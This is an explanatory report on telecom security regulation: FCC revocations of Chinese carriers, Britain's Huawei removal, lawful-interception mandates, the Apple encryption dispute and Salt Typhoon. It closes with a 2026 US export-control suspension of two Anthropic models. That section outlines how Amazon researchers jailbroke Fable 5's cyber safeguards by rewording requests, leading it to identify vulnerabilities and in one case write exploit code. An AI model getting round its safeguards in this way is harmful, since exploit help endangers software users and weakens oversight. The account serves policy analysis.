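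The size of a penalty also affects whether a regulator will impose it. Revoking all of a network's licences would hurt customers, lenders and suppliers, so a regulator will look for reasons to avoid it. Shortening a licence by a few months, or ending it in one area, does less damage, so a regulator can realistically do it.

Even a precise duty with an automatic penalty depends on whether the regulator is willing to enforce it. The FCC gave DISH and EchoStar more time in 2020 and 2024, then gave the buyers new deadlines in 2026. The FCC had a defensible reason for each decision, but together the decisions moved the final date for local coverage in the main band from 2023 to 2036.

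## How have governments removed telecom operators or suppliers on security grounds?

In 2021 the FCC removed China Telecom's American subsidiary from the US market, mainly because the Chinese state owned it. The subsidiary could not remedy that objection itself, whereas EchoStar could have kept its licences by building its network. Britain has acted against a supplier instead, ordering its telecom operators to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei.

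### Section 214 and Team Telecom

Under section 214 of the Communications Act, a carrier needs a certificate from the FCC before it can operate a line for interstate or international communications. The FCC can attach any conditions it thinks the public interest requires. In 1999 it gave all carriers blanket authority to operate domestic lines without applying, but it can still withdraw that authority from a particular company. A carrier must still apply for its own authorisation to handle international traffic.

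When an applicant has significant foreign owners, the FCC asks for advice from Team Telecom, a group of agencies led by the Justice Department that also includes the departments of Defense and Homeland Security. The group was informal until an executive order made it a committee in April 2020. It can recommend that the FCC refuse an application, or grant it only if the company signs a mitigation agreement, a set of security promises. The FCC then makes compliance with the agreement a condition of the authorisation.

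Recent agreements typically require a company to keep US customer records in the United States, let the agencies vet staff who handle sensitive systems, restrict access from abroad and admit auditors. They often also cover help with lawful interception. The agreements Google and Meta signed in 2021 for a Pacific cable required them to assess risks to sensitive data every year and be able to stop traffic on the cable within 24 hours.

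Team Telecom sometimes concludes that no agreement with an applicant would be enough. China Mobile, another state-owned carrier, applied in 2011. The agencies recommended refusal in July 2018, and the FCC refused in 2019, according to the D.C. Circuit (2023), the federal appeals court in Washington.

### China Telecom's five promises

The FCC first authorised China Telecom to carry international traffic to and from the United States in July 2001. In July 2007 its American subsidiary, now called China Telecom (Americas), gave the Justice Department, the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security a three-page letter that made five main promises. The FCC made compliance with the letter a condition of the company's international authorisations.

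According to the FCC's *Order on Revocation and Termination* (2021), the company later broke two of those promises, including one to take "all practicable measures" to prevent unauthorised access to US records. While negotiating the letter, the company had said it would tell the government before storing such records abroad. In 2016 it admitted it had stored some abroad at times between May 2013 and June 2014. In 2021 its foreign affiliates, including those in China, could still reach US records through a shared database, and the company failed to give the agencies logs of who had used it.

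The other promise was to notify the agencies of any action that required an application to the FCC. In 2010 the company twice applied for signalling codes without telling the agencies. Networks use these codes as addresses when they pass calls between countries. The company argued that such applications were trivial and that the letter covered only important ones, but the letter made no such exception.

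A Senate subcommittee reported in June 2020 that Team Telecom had visited the company only twice in more than ten years. Jessica Rosenworcel, who chaired the FCC at the time of the revocation, accepted the subcommittee's broader criticism that the government did too little to oversee such carriers once they were licensed. The 2007 letter imposed duties on the company, but the government stationed no one there to check that it met them, whereas the NRC has resident inspectors at nuclear plants.

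### From recommendation to revocation

On 9 April 2020 the agencies recommended that the FCC revoke the company's international authorisations. They cited the broken promises and changes since 2007. The US government had come to regard China as a leading source of cyberattacks and espionage, and a 2017 Chinese law required companies to cooperate with state cybersecurity inspections.

The FCC asked the company to explain why the FCC should not begin revocation proceedings. The company replied in June with a 72-page brief. In December 2020 the FCC opened the proceedings, invited public comments and accepted another 62 pages of argument from the company. The FCC adopted the revocation order unanimously in October 2021 and published it on 2 November.

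The order gave two separate grounds. First, the FCC found that the Chinese government could use the company to spy on or disrupt American communications, and that the company had shown it could not be trusted. Second, the company had wilfully broken the conditions attached to its international authorisations, so the FCC terminated them. The law firm Crowell & Moring's note on the case, *Team Telecom Recommends that the FCC Revoke China Telecom's Authorizations*, points out that the 2007 letter made any breach an independent ground for revocation.

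China Telecom complained that Team Telecom dictated terms "on a take-it-or-leave-it basis". In October 2021 the company offered to consider stricter conditions and said the agencies had refused to discuss them. The FCC replied that the company had passed up earlier chances to propose some. It also agreed with the agencies that a mitigation agreement works only if the government can trust the company to follow it. A regulator that distrusts a licensee therefore cannot depend on licence conditions unless it can check compliance without relying on the licensee's own reports.

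The company asked for at least 18 months to wind down, partly because many of its mobile customers had chosen it for its Chinese-language support. The FCC gave it 60 days, required at least 30 days' notice to customers, and published a guide in English and Chinese to other providers. Customers had plenty of alternatives, so the FCC could remove this operator much faster than it could have removed a national network.

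### How much process the court required

China Telecom appealed, arguing that the security risk was speculative and that it should have had access to the government's evidence, a live hearing before a neutral judge and a chance to correct any problems.

The D.C. Circuit rejected all of this on 20 December 2022. In *China Telecom (Americas) Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission*, Judge Edwards (2022) explained that the Communications Act prescribes no procedure for revoking a section 214 authorisation, so the FCC was free to decide the case on written submissions. To decide whether the Constitution required more than that, the court weighed the company's interest in keeping its authorisations, the chance that extra procedures would prevent a mistake, and the government's interest in acting without them. The company had a lot to lose, but it did not dispute the most important facts,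 which were that the Chinese state ultimately owned it and that it had the technical means to monitor and disrupt traffic. The decision also did not depend on whether a witness was telling the truth, which is when a live hearing helps most.

The Administrative Procedure Act generally gives licensees a chance to comply before they lose a licence, but it makes exceptions for wilful breaches and for cases where public safety or the public interest requires faster action. The court held that, in any event, the FCC had given China Telecom enough chances. More chances would have been futile, since the company appeared to concede that it could not comply to the government's satisfaction.

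The court also deferred heavily to the government on the security risk. It said that the FCC "need not wait for a risk to materialize" and that judges are poorly placed to second-guess national security assessments. The judges privately read classified evidence that the FCC had submitted. They did not rely on it, but they found nothing in it that would have helped the company.

The decision therefore rested on what China Telecom could do and who could compel it to, without proof that it had spied on anyone. The NRC can similarly close a reactor because of "potentially hazardous conditions", but outsiders can hardly test a prediction about what a foreign government will do in the way an engineer can inspect a pipe. The broken promises were easier to verify, and the court held that they justified revocation on their own.

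In 2023 the D.C. Circuit upheld the revocation of authorisations held by two smaller Chinese-owned carriers, Pacific Networks and ComNet. In December 2024 another appeals court upheld the revocation for China Unicom's American subsidiary in *China Unicom (Americas) Ops. v. FCC*. Judge Collins (2024) wrote the court's opinion, and one of the three judges dissented.

China Unicom argued that the FCC had no power to revoke its certificates. The Communications Act expressly allows the agency to revoke radio licences, but section 214 does not mention revocation. The FCC won, but it took years of litigation to establish a power that Congress could have written into the section.

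### What revocation left behind

The 2021 order required China Telecom (Americas) to stop the services that depended on its section 214 authority. The order did not close the company or make it sell its equipment. Section 214 generally covers only "common carriers", which offer telecommunications to the public, and the FCC does not currently apply it to internet-based services. The company could therefore keep data centres and points of presence, the sites where its network connects to others.

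Some of the risks the FCC had identified came from these facilities. The court noted that the company could manipulate data passing through its points of presence, and that as an internet provider it had access to routers and servers that forward traffic. The FCC had also found that the company's network misrouted large amounts of traffic, sometimes for months and sometimes including US government traffic. Misrouting can be accidental, but whatever the cause, ending the company's telephone services would not prevent it.

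The FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats in Domestic Telecommunications Service* (2026), a proposal of 30 April, describes further gaps. The revocations did not cover the companies' affiliates and subsidiaries, which kept their blanket authority to offer domestic services. A company could also sell wireless broadband without advance review if it used approved equipment on unlicensed frequencies. In a comment that July, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026), a Washington think tank, argued that blanket authority still allowed firms linked to foreign adversaries to buy and operate American network infrastructure.

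Revocation may even have reduced what the government could find out about the companies. The 2007 promises were conditions of the international authorisations, so once the FCC had revoked those authorisations, it could no longer enforce the promises by threatening revocation. In the April 2026 proposal, the FCC asked the industry whether other carriers still connected with the companies it had removed, which suggests that it did not know.

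In April 2024, the FCC classified broadband as a telecommunications service and ordered Chinese carriers to stop providing it. A federal appeals court struck down the classification in January 2025.

### The FCC's wider restrictions

Since then the FCC has used several of its other powers. Many of the new measures depend on the Covered List, which names equipment and services that US security agencies consider an unacceptable risk. The list includes products from the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE, and services from the carriers that lost their authorisations.

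In 2025 the FCC made it much harder for companies on the list, or controlled by a foreign adversary, to get licences for undersea cables. It also stopped recognising equipment-testing laboratories with such owners. In October 2026 it voted to block Chinese labs from testing US equipment (Neenan, 2026, *FCC Votes to Block Chinese Labs from Testing U.S. Equipment*).

A January 2026 rule addresses the shortage of information by requiring holders of a broad range of FCC authorisations to declare whether a foreign adversary controls them. A 10% stake creates a presumption of control, and controlled companies must disclose anyone holding 5% or more, according to CAICT's *United States*, a summary by a Chinese government research institute. The rule also created a shorter revocation procedure, in which the FCC sends a notice of the problem, orders the holder to explain and then revokes the authorisation.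 The FCC can skip the notice if the breach was wilful or public safety requires it.

The FCC has also acted under its robocall rules. On 8 December 2025 its enforcement staff ordered Hong Kong-based affiliates of China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom to correct their filings in a database of measures against robocalls, according to *FCC First* (Rupy, Conley and Laughlin, 2025). If the FCC removes a company from this database, American carriers must stop accepting its calls, so removal can cut off a foreign carrier that has no section 214 authorisation to revoke.

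That month the FCC also asked how to restrict access to phone numbers for internet telephone companies on the Covered List. On 19 November 2026 it barred the three Chinese carriers from obtaining US numbers directly, as Mack reported in *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers* (2026). The vote also restricted providers that use Huawei or ZTE equipment, according to 720 The Voice's *FCC Blocks Chinese Firms From U.S. Phone Number Access* (2026). China responded that the FCC had abused its powers and exaggerated the risks without solid evidence, according to a Hindi-language report by the state broadcaster CRI (2026).

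The April 2026 proposal would go furthest. It would end blanket domestic authority for every company on the Covered List, including affiliates, though each could apply individually. The FCC also asked whether to ban American carriers from connecting with these companies, or with any data centre or point of presence they own. Such a ban would let a company keep its buildings but make them much less useful. Capacity's *FCC eyes curbs on Chinese operators' data centres and interconnection rights* (2026) predicts that others would face more complex routing and higher compliance costs, and that traffic between the United States and Asia would gradually change.

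### Britain's direction on Huawei

British operators had installed Huawei's equipment throughout their networks, but Huawei does not run a public network in Britain itself, so the government could not remove it by revoking an operator's licence. Huawei paid for a centre in Banbury that had examined its products since 2010 under the oversight of British security officials. In 2019 the centre's oversight board reported serious defects in Huawei's software engineering, though it did not attribute them to interference by the Chinese state.

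In January 2020 the British government decided to keep Huawei out of the most sensitive parts of networks and cap its share elsewhere at 35%. That May the United States restricted Huawei's access to chips made with American technology. British security officials concluded that they could no longer be confident of assessing Huawei's future products. In July the government announced that operators would have to remove Huawei from their 5G networks.

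It did not yet have a general legal power to enforce this. The Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 lets a minister designate a supplier on national security grounds and direct operators to limit or stop using its products, if the direction is proportionate. Operators that disobey face fines of up to 10% of turnover, or £100,000 a day for a continuing breach. On 13 October 2022 the government issued a direction to 35 operators, with these main deadlines:

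| Deadline | What operators must do |
|---|---|
| Immediately | Install no new Huawei equipment in 5G networks |
| 28 January 2023 | Remove Huawei equipment from sites important to national security |
| 31 October 2023 | Reduce Huawei to no more than 35% of full-fibre access networks |
| 31 December 2023 | Remove Huawei from the network core, which authenticates users and routes their traffic |
| End of 2027 | Remove all Huawei equipment from 5G networks |

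The government originally wanted the core cleared by January 2023, but it allowed another 11 months after operators warned of delays from the pandemic and supply shortages. BT, the largest operator, missed the later date because it had not finished moving some older 2G and 3G services.

The deadline for 5G is long because the equipment is hard to replace. In July 2020 BT and Vodafone told a parliamentary committee that they needed at least five years, and that moving much faster would leave customers without a signal while engineers changed the masts. Early 5G equipment also relied on 4G equipment from the same manufacturer, so operators often had to replace both.

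The British government estimated that its 2020 decisions would cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years. BT estimated its own share at about £500 million. British operators bear these costs themselves, whereas the United States pays smaller carriers to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment. Congress provided $1.9 billion for this in 2020, which covered less than half of the approved costs, and authorised about $3 billion more in December 2024. Before the second round of funding, many rural carriers left the equipment running because they could not afford to replace it.

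## Which technical capabilities can the law make a telecom operator build in?

Britain's direction on Huawei required operators to remove equipment from their networks, but governments can also require operators to add capabilities. The usual requirement is lawful interception, the ability to copy one customer's calls or messages to the police when the operator receives a warrant. This is a mandated capability, meaning that the operator must build it into its system before anyone asks to use it.

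### The American act of 1994

On an old copper network, police with a court order could attach a recorder to the suspect's line. Digital switches and mobile phones made this harder. Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) in October 1994 so that police could still carry out surveillance as technology changed, according to the Congressional Research Service report of the same name.

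The U.S. Code's *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (1994) lists four things a carrier must be able to do when it receives a court order or other lawful authorisation:

- isolate one subscriber's communications and let the government intercept them, without including anyone else's
- isolate information that identifies calls, such as the numbers dialled, if the carrier can reasonably obtain it
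- deliver both to a government location away from the carrier's premises
- do all this unobtrusively, while protecting other customers' privacy and the secrecy of the surveillance

The act does not let police require or forbid any specific design. Industry bodies write the technical standards, and a carrier that follows a published standard counts as compliant. Under the U.S. Code's *Systems security and integrity* (1994) and the sections that follow it, an agency or anyone else can ask the FCC to write a standard if none exists or if they think the existing one is deficient. A carrier must meet its obligations even when there is no standard. Like many British nuclear licence conditions, the act sets the required result and lets engineers choose the method.

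The act does not require a carrier to decrypt what a customer has encrypted, unless the carrier supplied the encryption and has the information needed to undo it. A company can therefore sell encryption without holding the keys. The act also exempts "information services", which include email and most messaging apps. In 2005 the FCC extended the act to broadband providers and to internet telephone services that connect to the ordinary telephone network, because they were replacing much of the local telephone service.

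A court can enforce these duties only if the police have no reasonable alternative and the carrier could reasonably have complied with available technology. The government had to pay for changes to equipment installed by the start of 1995, unless the carrier replaced or substantially upgraded that equipment. The act also requires one of the carrier's employees to activate each interception inside its switching premises, so the police cannot start one there by themselves.

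CALEA is a general law that applies to carriers whether or not they hold an FCC licence. The FCC can also add interception duties to an individual authorisation, as it has done through Team Telecom's agreements with foreign-owned carriers.

### Britain's secret notices

The British government can require a single company to maintain the ability to help with surveillance warrants. The *Investigatory Powers Act 2016, Section 253* (2016) lets the Secretary of State, in practice the Home Secretary, impose this duty by giving an operator a technical capability notice. The notice can require the operator to remove encryption that the operator itself applied, where this is reasonably practicable. The term "operator" is broad enough to include companies that offer messaging or online storage, and under the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* (2016) a notice can bind a company abroad and require it to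 do things there.

Before giving a notice, the Home Secretary must consult the company and consider the cost, the technical feasibility and the number of users affected. A Judicial Commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge, must then approve the decision as necessary and proportionate. Reading a customer's messages still requires a separate warrant. The company may not reveal that it has received a notice without the Home Secretary's permission.

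A company that objects to a notice can ask for a review. The Home Secretary must then consult a Judicial Commissioner and a technical board with members from industry and government, and needs a judge's approval again to keep the notice in force. Under the 2016 act, the company did not have to comply during the review. A 2024 amendment still lets it wait before building anything new, but forbids changes in the meantime that would reduce its existing ability to help the authorities.

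The 2024 act also created notification notices, which require a company to warn the Home Secretary before it makes specified changes to its services, such as adding encryption. The warning gives the government time to issue a capability notice before customers receive the new feature, but no power to veto the change.

These duties also come from general law. Britain abolished individual licences for running telecoms networks in 2003, so the Home Secretary has no licence to revoke and must ask a court to enforce a notice.

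### The Apple dispute

Apple normally holds the encryption keys to the backups and photos that customers store in iCloud, so it can hand over that data under a warrant. Its optional Advanced Data Protection feature keeps the keys for most data only on the customer's own devices, so Apple cannot read that data.

Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor* reports that the Home Office gave Apple a notice in January 2025 requiring access to the data of users worldwide, including those with the extra protection. The Washington Post revealed the notice on 7 February. Later that month Apple announced that it would withdraw the extra protection from Britain. The Record explained that Apple could not legally confirm that a notice was the reason.

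Apple also challenged the government at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears complaints about surveillance. The government wanted to keep even the existence of the case secret, but in April 2025 the tribunal published the names of the parties and the subject of the claim. The campaign groups Privacy International and Liberty brought a separate claim with two individuals.

American pressure had a more immediate effect than the litigation. On 19 August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data. On 1 October the Financial Times reported that the Home Office had issued a new order in September that covered only British users. Five days later the tribunal dismissed Apple's claim, with both sides' agreement, because of a "change in circumstances".

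Apple began a second claim in July 2026. At a hearing that September the government still refused to confirm or deny that any notice existed. In February Britain's information regulator, the ICO, had ruled in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) that freedom of information law allowed the government to refuse. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2026), in its judgment of 19 November, quoted a letter it had received from two members of the US Congress. They wrote that Britain had let Apple brief the US Attorney General and Vice President but had forbidden it to discuss the details with Congress.

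In that judgment the tribunal confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice. The judges said "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew this (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK can't keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*). They accepted that publishing the notice's contents would damage national security (*UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice*, 2026), so the terms remain secret.

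The tribunal has not yet decided whether the notice is lawful, and should hear that question in the first half of 2027. Apple argues that the act does not let the government regulate the security of a company's services, and that the notice interferes with privacy more than its purpose requires. British customers still cannot turn the feature on.

*UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) suggests that Apple effectively complied by withdrawing the feature. If so, the notice gave the government access without requiring Apple to build anything, and customers who wanted stronger protection lost it. CALEA would probably not have covered the feature, since Apple does not hold the keys and online storage is an information service.

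### Australia's limit and India's licences

Australia passed its own assistance law in December 2018. Agencies can ask a company for voluntary help or order it to provide help it can already give. To make a company build a new capability, the Attorney-General must issue a technical capability notice with the communications minister's agreement. The law covers phone makers and foreign online services as well as telecom operators.

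No notice may require a company to build a "systemic weakness" into its encryption or stop it from repairing one. The law defines this as a weakness that affects a whole class of technology, and specifically rules out a new ability to decrypt. It allows a weakness introduced only into devices connected with a particular person, if this is not likely to endanger anyone else's information. An order to make every user's protected backups readable, like the one Apple reportedly received in Britain, would seem to break this rule.

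The limit is hardest to apply when a company builds a tool for one suspect's phone that it could reuse on others. A company that believes a capability notice exceeds the legal limit can have a technical expert and a former judge assess it. Critics objected that ministers, rather than judges, issue the notices, and in 2020 the official who reviews Australia's security laws recommended independent approval. The definition has had little testing because, in the law's first years, agencies relied mainly on voluntary requests and reported issuing no capability notices.

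India writes interception duties into the operator's licence. Licensees must install monitoring equipment at their own expense and connect it to a government system that lets security agencies intercept communications without going through the operator's staff. CALEA guards against this by requiring a company employee to activate each interception. Indian licences also forbid operators to use bulk encryption, which would hide all the traffic on a link. A 2023 telecoms act provides for replacing the licences with "authorisations", which can carry similar duties.

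| Country | Source of the duty | If the company refuses |
|---|---|---|
| United States | General statute | A court can order compliance and impose a penalty of up to $10,000 a day |
| Britain | Notice to one company under a general statute | The Home Secretary can ask a court for an order |
| Australia | Notice to one company under a general statute | A court can impose a penalty, set at up to about A$10 million in 2018 |
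| India | Licence condition | The government can fine the operator, or suspend or end its licence |

A licence condition binds only licensees, but it can give a government influence over other companies. In 2010 India threatened to make its mobile operators stop carrying BlackBerry's encrypted services unless security agencies gained access. BlackBerry, which depended on those operators to reach its customers, eventually provided access to consumer messages. It maintained that it could not unlock corporate customers' email because those customers held the keys.

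### Vodafone Greece

Between August 2004 and March 2005, intruders used the interception functions in Vodafone Greece's network to tap more than 100 mobile phones. Their targets included Prime Minister Kostas Karamanlis, several ministers and senior security officials.

Ericsson, which made the switches, had included the interception functions in a software update. Vodafone had not bought the companion system that operators use to manage and record lawful taps, so it lacked the records that might have exposed the functions' misuse. Ericsson found the intruders' software only while investigating why some text messages had failed to arrive.

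Vodafone removed the software soon after learning of it, which stopped the tapping but made it harder to identify the intruders. The Greek authority for communications privacy fined the company €76 million in 2006. Of the known cases, this is the clearest evidence against mandated capabilities, because the intruders listened through the function that manufacturers build to satisfy interception laws.

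### Salt Typhoon

In September 2024 the American press revealed that Chinese state-backed hackers, whom Microsoft calls Salt Typhoon, had broken into US telecom networks. They infiltrated at least eight American communications companies. Nextgov's *It's time to rethink how wiretaps work after Chinese hack, experts say* (2024) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the hackers might have had access for months to the systems used for court-ordered wiretaps.

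That November the FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, confirmed that the hackers had stolen customers' call records and intercepted the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. They had also copied information that law enforcement had requested under court orders. A foreign intelligence service could use such information to learn which of its agents the United States was watching.

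In April 2025 the cryptographer Matt Blaze told Congress that CALEA had made the intrusions possible (The Washington Times, 2025). The public evidence does not fully establish this. The Congressional Research Service's *Salt Typhoon Hacks of Telecommunications Companies and Federal Response Implications* (2025) noted that the government had not disclosed which systems the hackers targeted. Later official advice said the hackers exploited publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses. They could probably have stolen call records from a network with no interception function. The copied surveillance information supports Blaze's view better, since it suggests that the interception function was worth attacking even if the hackers did not enter through it.

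Information from wiretaps is also at risk after it reaches the government. In 2026 hackers broke into a network the FBI uses to manage wiretaps and other surveillance, and the Justice Department classed the breach as a "major incident", according to Bloomberg's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a 'Major Incident'* (2026).

### The security duty that lasted ten months

On 15 January 2025, five days before the change of administration, the FCC ruled that CALEA already obliged carriers to secure their networks against unlawful interception. It relied on the section that requires a carrier to ensure that interceptions happen only with lawful authorisation and the active involvement of one of its employees. In the FCC's view, carriers were unlikely to meet this duty without basic precautions such as changing default passwords, fixing known flaws and requiring more than a password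 to log in. The FCC also proposed rules that would have required a wide range of communications companies to write and follow cybersecurity plans.

Three industry associations asked the agency to reconsider. On 20 November 2025, under Brendan Carr, it rescinded the ruling and withdrew the proposed rules. The FCC's *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025) gives several legal reasons. The section covers interceptions "within its switching premises", but the January ruling had applied it to the whole network. It also concerns communications in transit, but the precautions would protect stored data too. Finally, the FCC could not enforce the act itself without first adopting rules, and Congress appeared to have left enforcement to the courts.

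The majority also thought the ruling was too vague to help, because it gave carriers no guidance on which weaknesses to fix first. It preferred voluntary cooperation, under which carriers had agreed to repair flaws faster, tighten access and share more information about threats. Anna Gomez, the dissenting commissioner, replied that "collaboration is not a substitute for obligation". Gomez (2025) argued in *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* that if the January ruling was unclear, the FCC should have improved it through public comment.

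The majority's reading fits the words "switching premises" better than the January ruling's does. But that did not justify abandoning the proposed rules, because the previous Commission had also cited other legal powers for them. American carriers must still maintain an interception function, but much of the security of the surrounding network depends on promises the FCC cannot enforce.

### Is it worth building the function in advance?

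An order is useful only if the company that receives it can carry it out. If a network cannot isolate one customer's calls, engineers must build that capability before they can carry out a court order to tap them, and the suspect may have stopped using the phone by then. A stop function, such as the one Google and Meta agreed to have for their Pacific cable, likewise lets an operator carry out a stop order without first having to build the means to do so.

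A general duty also prevents a company from gaining customers by making its service impossible to tap. The British government compares its notices to older powers, pointing out that a judge can authorise access to a criminal's home, parcels or car. It says it never has direct access to a company's systems or data.

An interception function creates a wider security risk than a house search because it can often reach any customer on the network, whereas searching one house does not make others easier to burgle. Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers* argues that weakening encryption for some users creates openings that hostile actors will exploit, and encourages other states to demand the same access. Criminals can also move to services outside the law's reach, while ordinary customers stay with the weaker one. After Salt Typhoon, CISA advised senior officials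 and politicians to use only end-to-end encrypted messaging, which prevents the network operator from reading their messages.

The intruders in Greece used an access function to listen for months without anyone noticing, but misuse of a stop function would cause an outage that the operator would see at once. The outage could still do serious damage if hospitals or emergency services depended on the system. The same concern applies to bills that would require AI developers to build in a shutdown function. A function is safer if it is narrow, requires an employee's approval and records each use. But an intruder with enough access to the network may be able to bypass the approval and erase the records, so the operator also has to secure the surrounding systems.

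## What happened when the US government imposed a licence requirement on two AI models?

In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic switched off its two newest models worldwide within hours of receiving a letter from the US Commerce Department. Congress had not created an operating licence for AI models, so the department used export law, which requires a licence to send certain goods and technology to foreigners.

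### From release to withdrawal

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations for cyber defence. Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block apparent hacking attempts. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company set the classifiers to block many harmless requests as well, to leave a margin for error.

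Anthropic had tested Fable 5 with the government before release and received its approval, according to a person close to the company cited in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). On 2 June President Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to give the government up to 30 days' access before a release. Participation was voluntary, and the order ruled out mandatory licensing.

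Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. By rewording their request, they got the model to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the administration, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

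At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. The requirement covered foreign nationals living in the United States without permanent residence, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company disobeyed. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer suing the government.

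Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, lost access while it was evaluating the two suspended models.

### The easing and the commitments

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily after the letter arrived. On 14 June more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

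On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 where the recipients were "certain trusted partners" on an attached list, their foreign employees or Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fortune (2026) reported that the public model, Fable 5, remained restricted. Lutnick lifted the requirement for both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July.

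In the letter of 30 June, Lutnick said Anthropic had committed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

Anthropic had also trained a new classifier to block the technique Amazon reported. It succeeds in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. The company promised the government earlier access to important new models and computing power for tests.

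### Two accounts of the flaw

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave the government's side. He claimed that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the company refused (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). He said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and called the export control a last resort. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, later told a House committee that the government had based the decision on its own evaluation of the risk.

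Anthropic described a much smaller problem. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the technique essentially involved asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and it found only minor vulnerabilities that were already known. The company said the government had given it only verbal evidence. It later reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit.

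Both sides agree that the Amazon researchers got past a safeguard. Anthropic has the better public evidence on how much this mattered, since it named the models that could do the same and the government never published its evaluation. Anthropic also says that researchers from the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". But Anthropic was defending its own product, and outsiders have not seen everything officials saw.

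The alleged refusal is harder to assess. Anthropic's statements of 12 and 30 June do not mention a request to fix or withdraw the model. Reuters' source said the administration first contacted the company on Friday, the day of the letter. If so, Anthropic had at most a few hours to investigate before the government concluded that the company would not cooperate.

The two sides may also have been applying different tests. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes between controlling a model because it adds to what an adversary can already do and controlling it because it has a dangerous capability at all. Anthropic's comparison with other models is a strong defence under the first test but largely irrelevant under the second. The first test avoids pointless restrictions, but a government that waits for proof that a model adds to an adversary's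 abilities may act too late, because it cannot take a capability back once it has spread. Lutnick did not say which test he used.

Hoefer also mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the government never raised this with the company. Such access would explain the letter's concern with foreign military intelligence better than the Amazon finding does.

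### What an "is informed" letter does

The Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations, which govern what American companies may send abroad. Some items need a licence because they are on a published control list. The bureau can also send a company an "is informed" letter, telling it that it now needs a licence for a particular item or customer. The requirement takes effect without public consultation, and the bureau does not normally publish the letter. It has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, sometimes before issuing a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026).

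One of the two provisions Lutnick cited was section 744.22(b) of the regulations. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, the bureau can require a licence for "specific exports" when there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Iran. Anthropic could apply for a licence, but the bureau reviews applications under this section with a presumption of denial, so the requirement worked much like a ban. The restriction ended because Lutnick removed the requirement.

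The other provision was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers emerging technologies essential to national security. It allows interim controls "such as by informing a person that a license is required", according to LegalFix's copy of the text. But the provision applies to technologies identified under an earlier subsection. According to the U.S. Code, identifying them is a regular process that involves several agencies and includes a period for public comment.

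Kessler told the House committee that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, S&P Global (2026) reported. That answer fits section 744.22, which mentions no such review, better than it fits section 4817. Four members of Congress had written to Lutnick on 18 June to ask whether the department had followed the statutory process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

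An export licence and an operating licence control different things:

| | US nuclear operating licence | Letter of 12 June |
|---|---|---|
| What needs permission | Possessing or running a reactor | Giving two named models to foreign nationals |
| Who needs permission | Every operator | Anthropic |
| Continuing duties | Operating limits, tests, reports and inspections | None beyond the need for a licence |
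| Reasons for a stop | Specific violations or hazards | A general risk that foreign military intelligence would get the models |

The three commitments of 30 June resemble licence conditions, but their detailed terms remain secret. They are more like the promises China Telecom made in its 2007 letter to US security agencies.

### Does answering a prompt export the model?

When someone abroad uses Fable 5, the weights stay on servers and the user receives only an answer. The legal dispute is mainly about whether this counts as an export.

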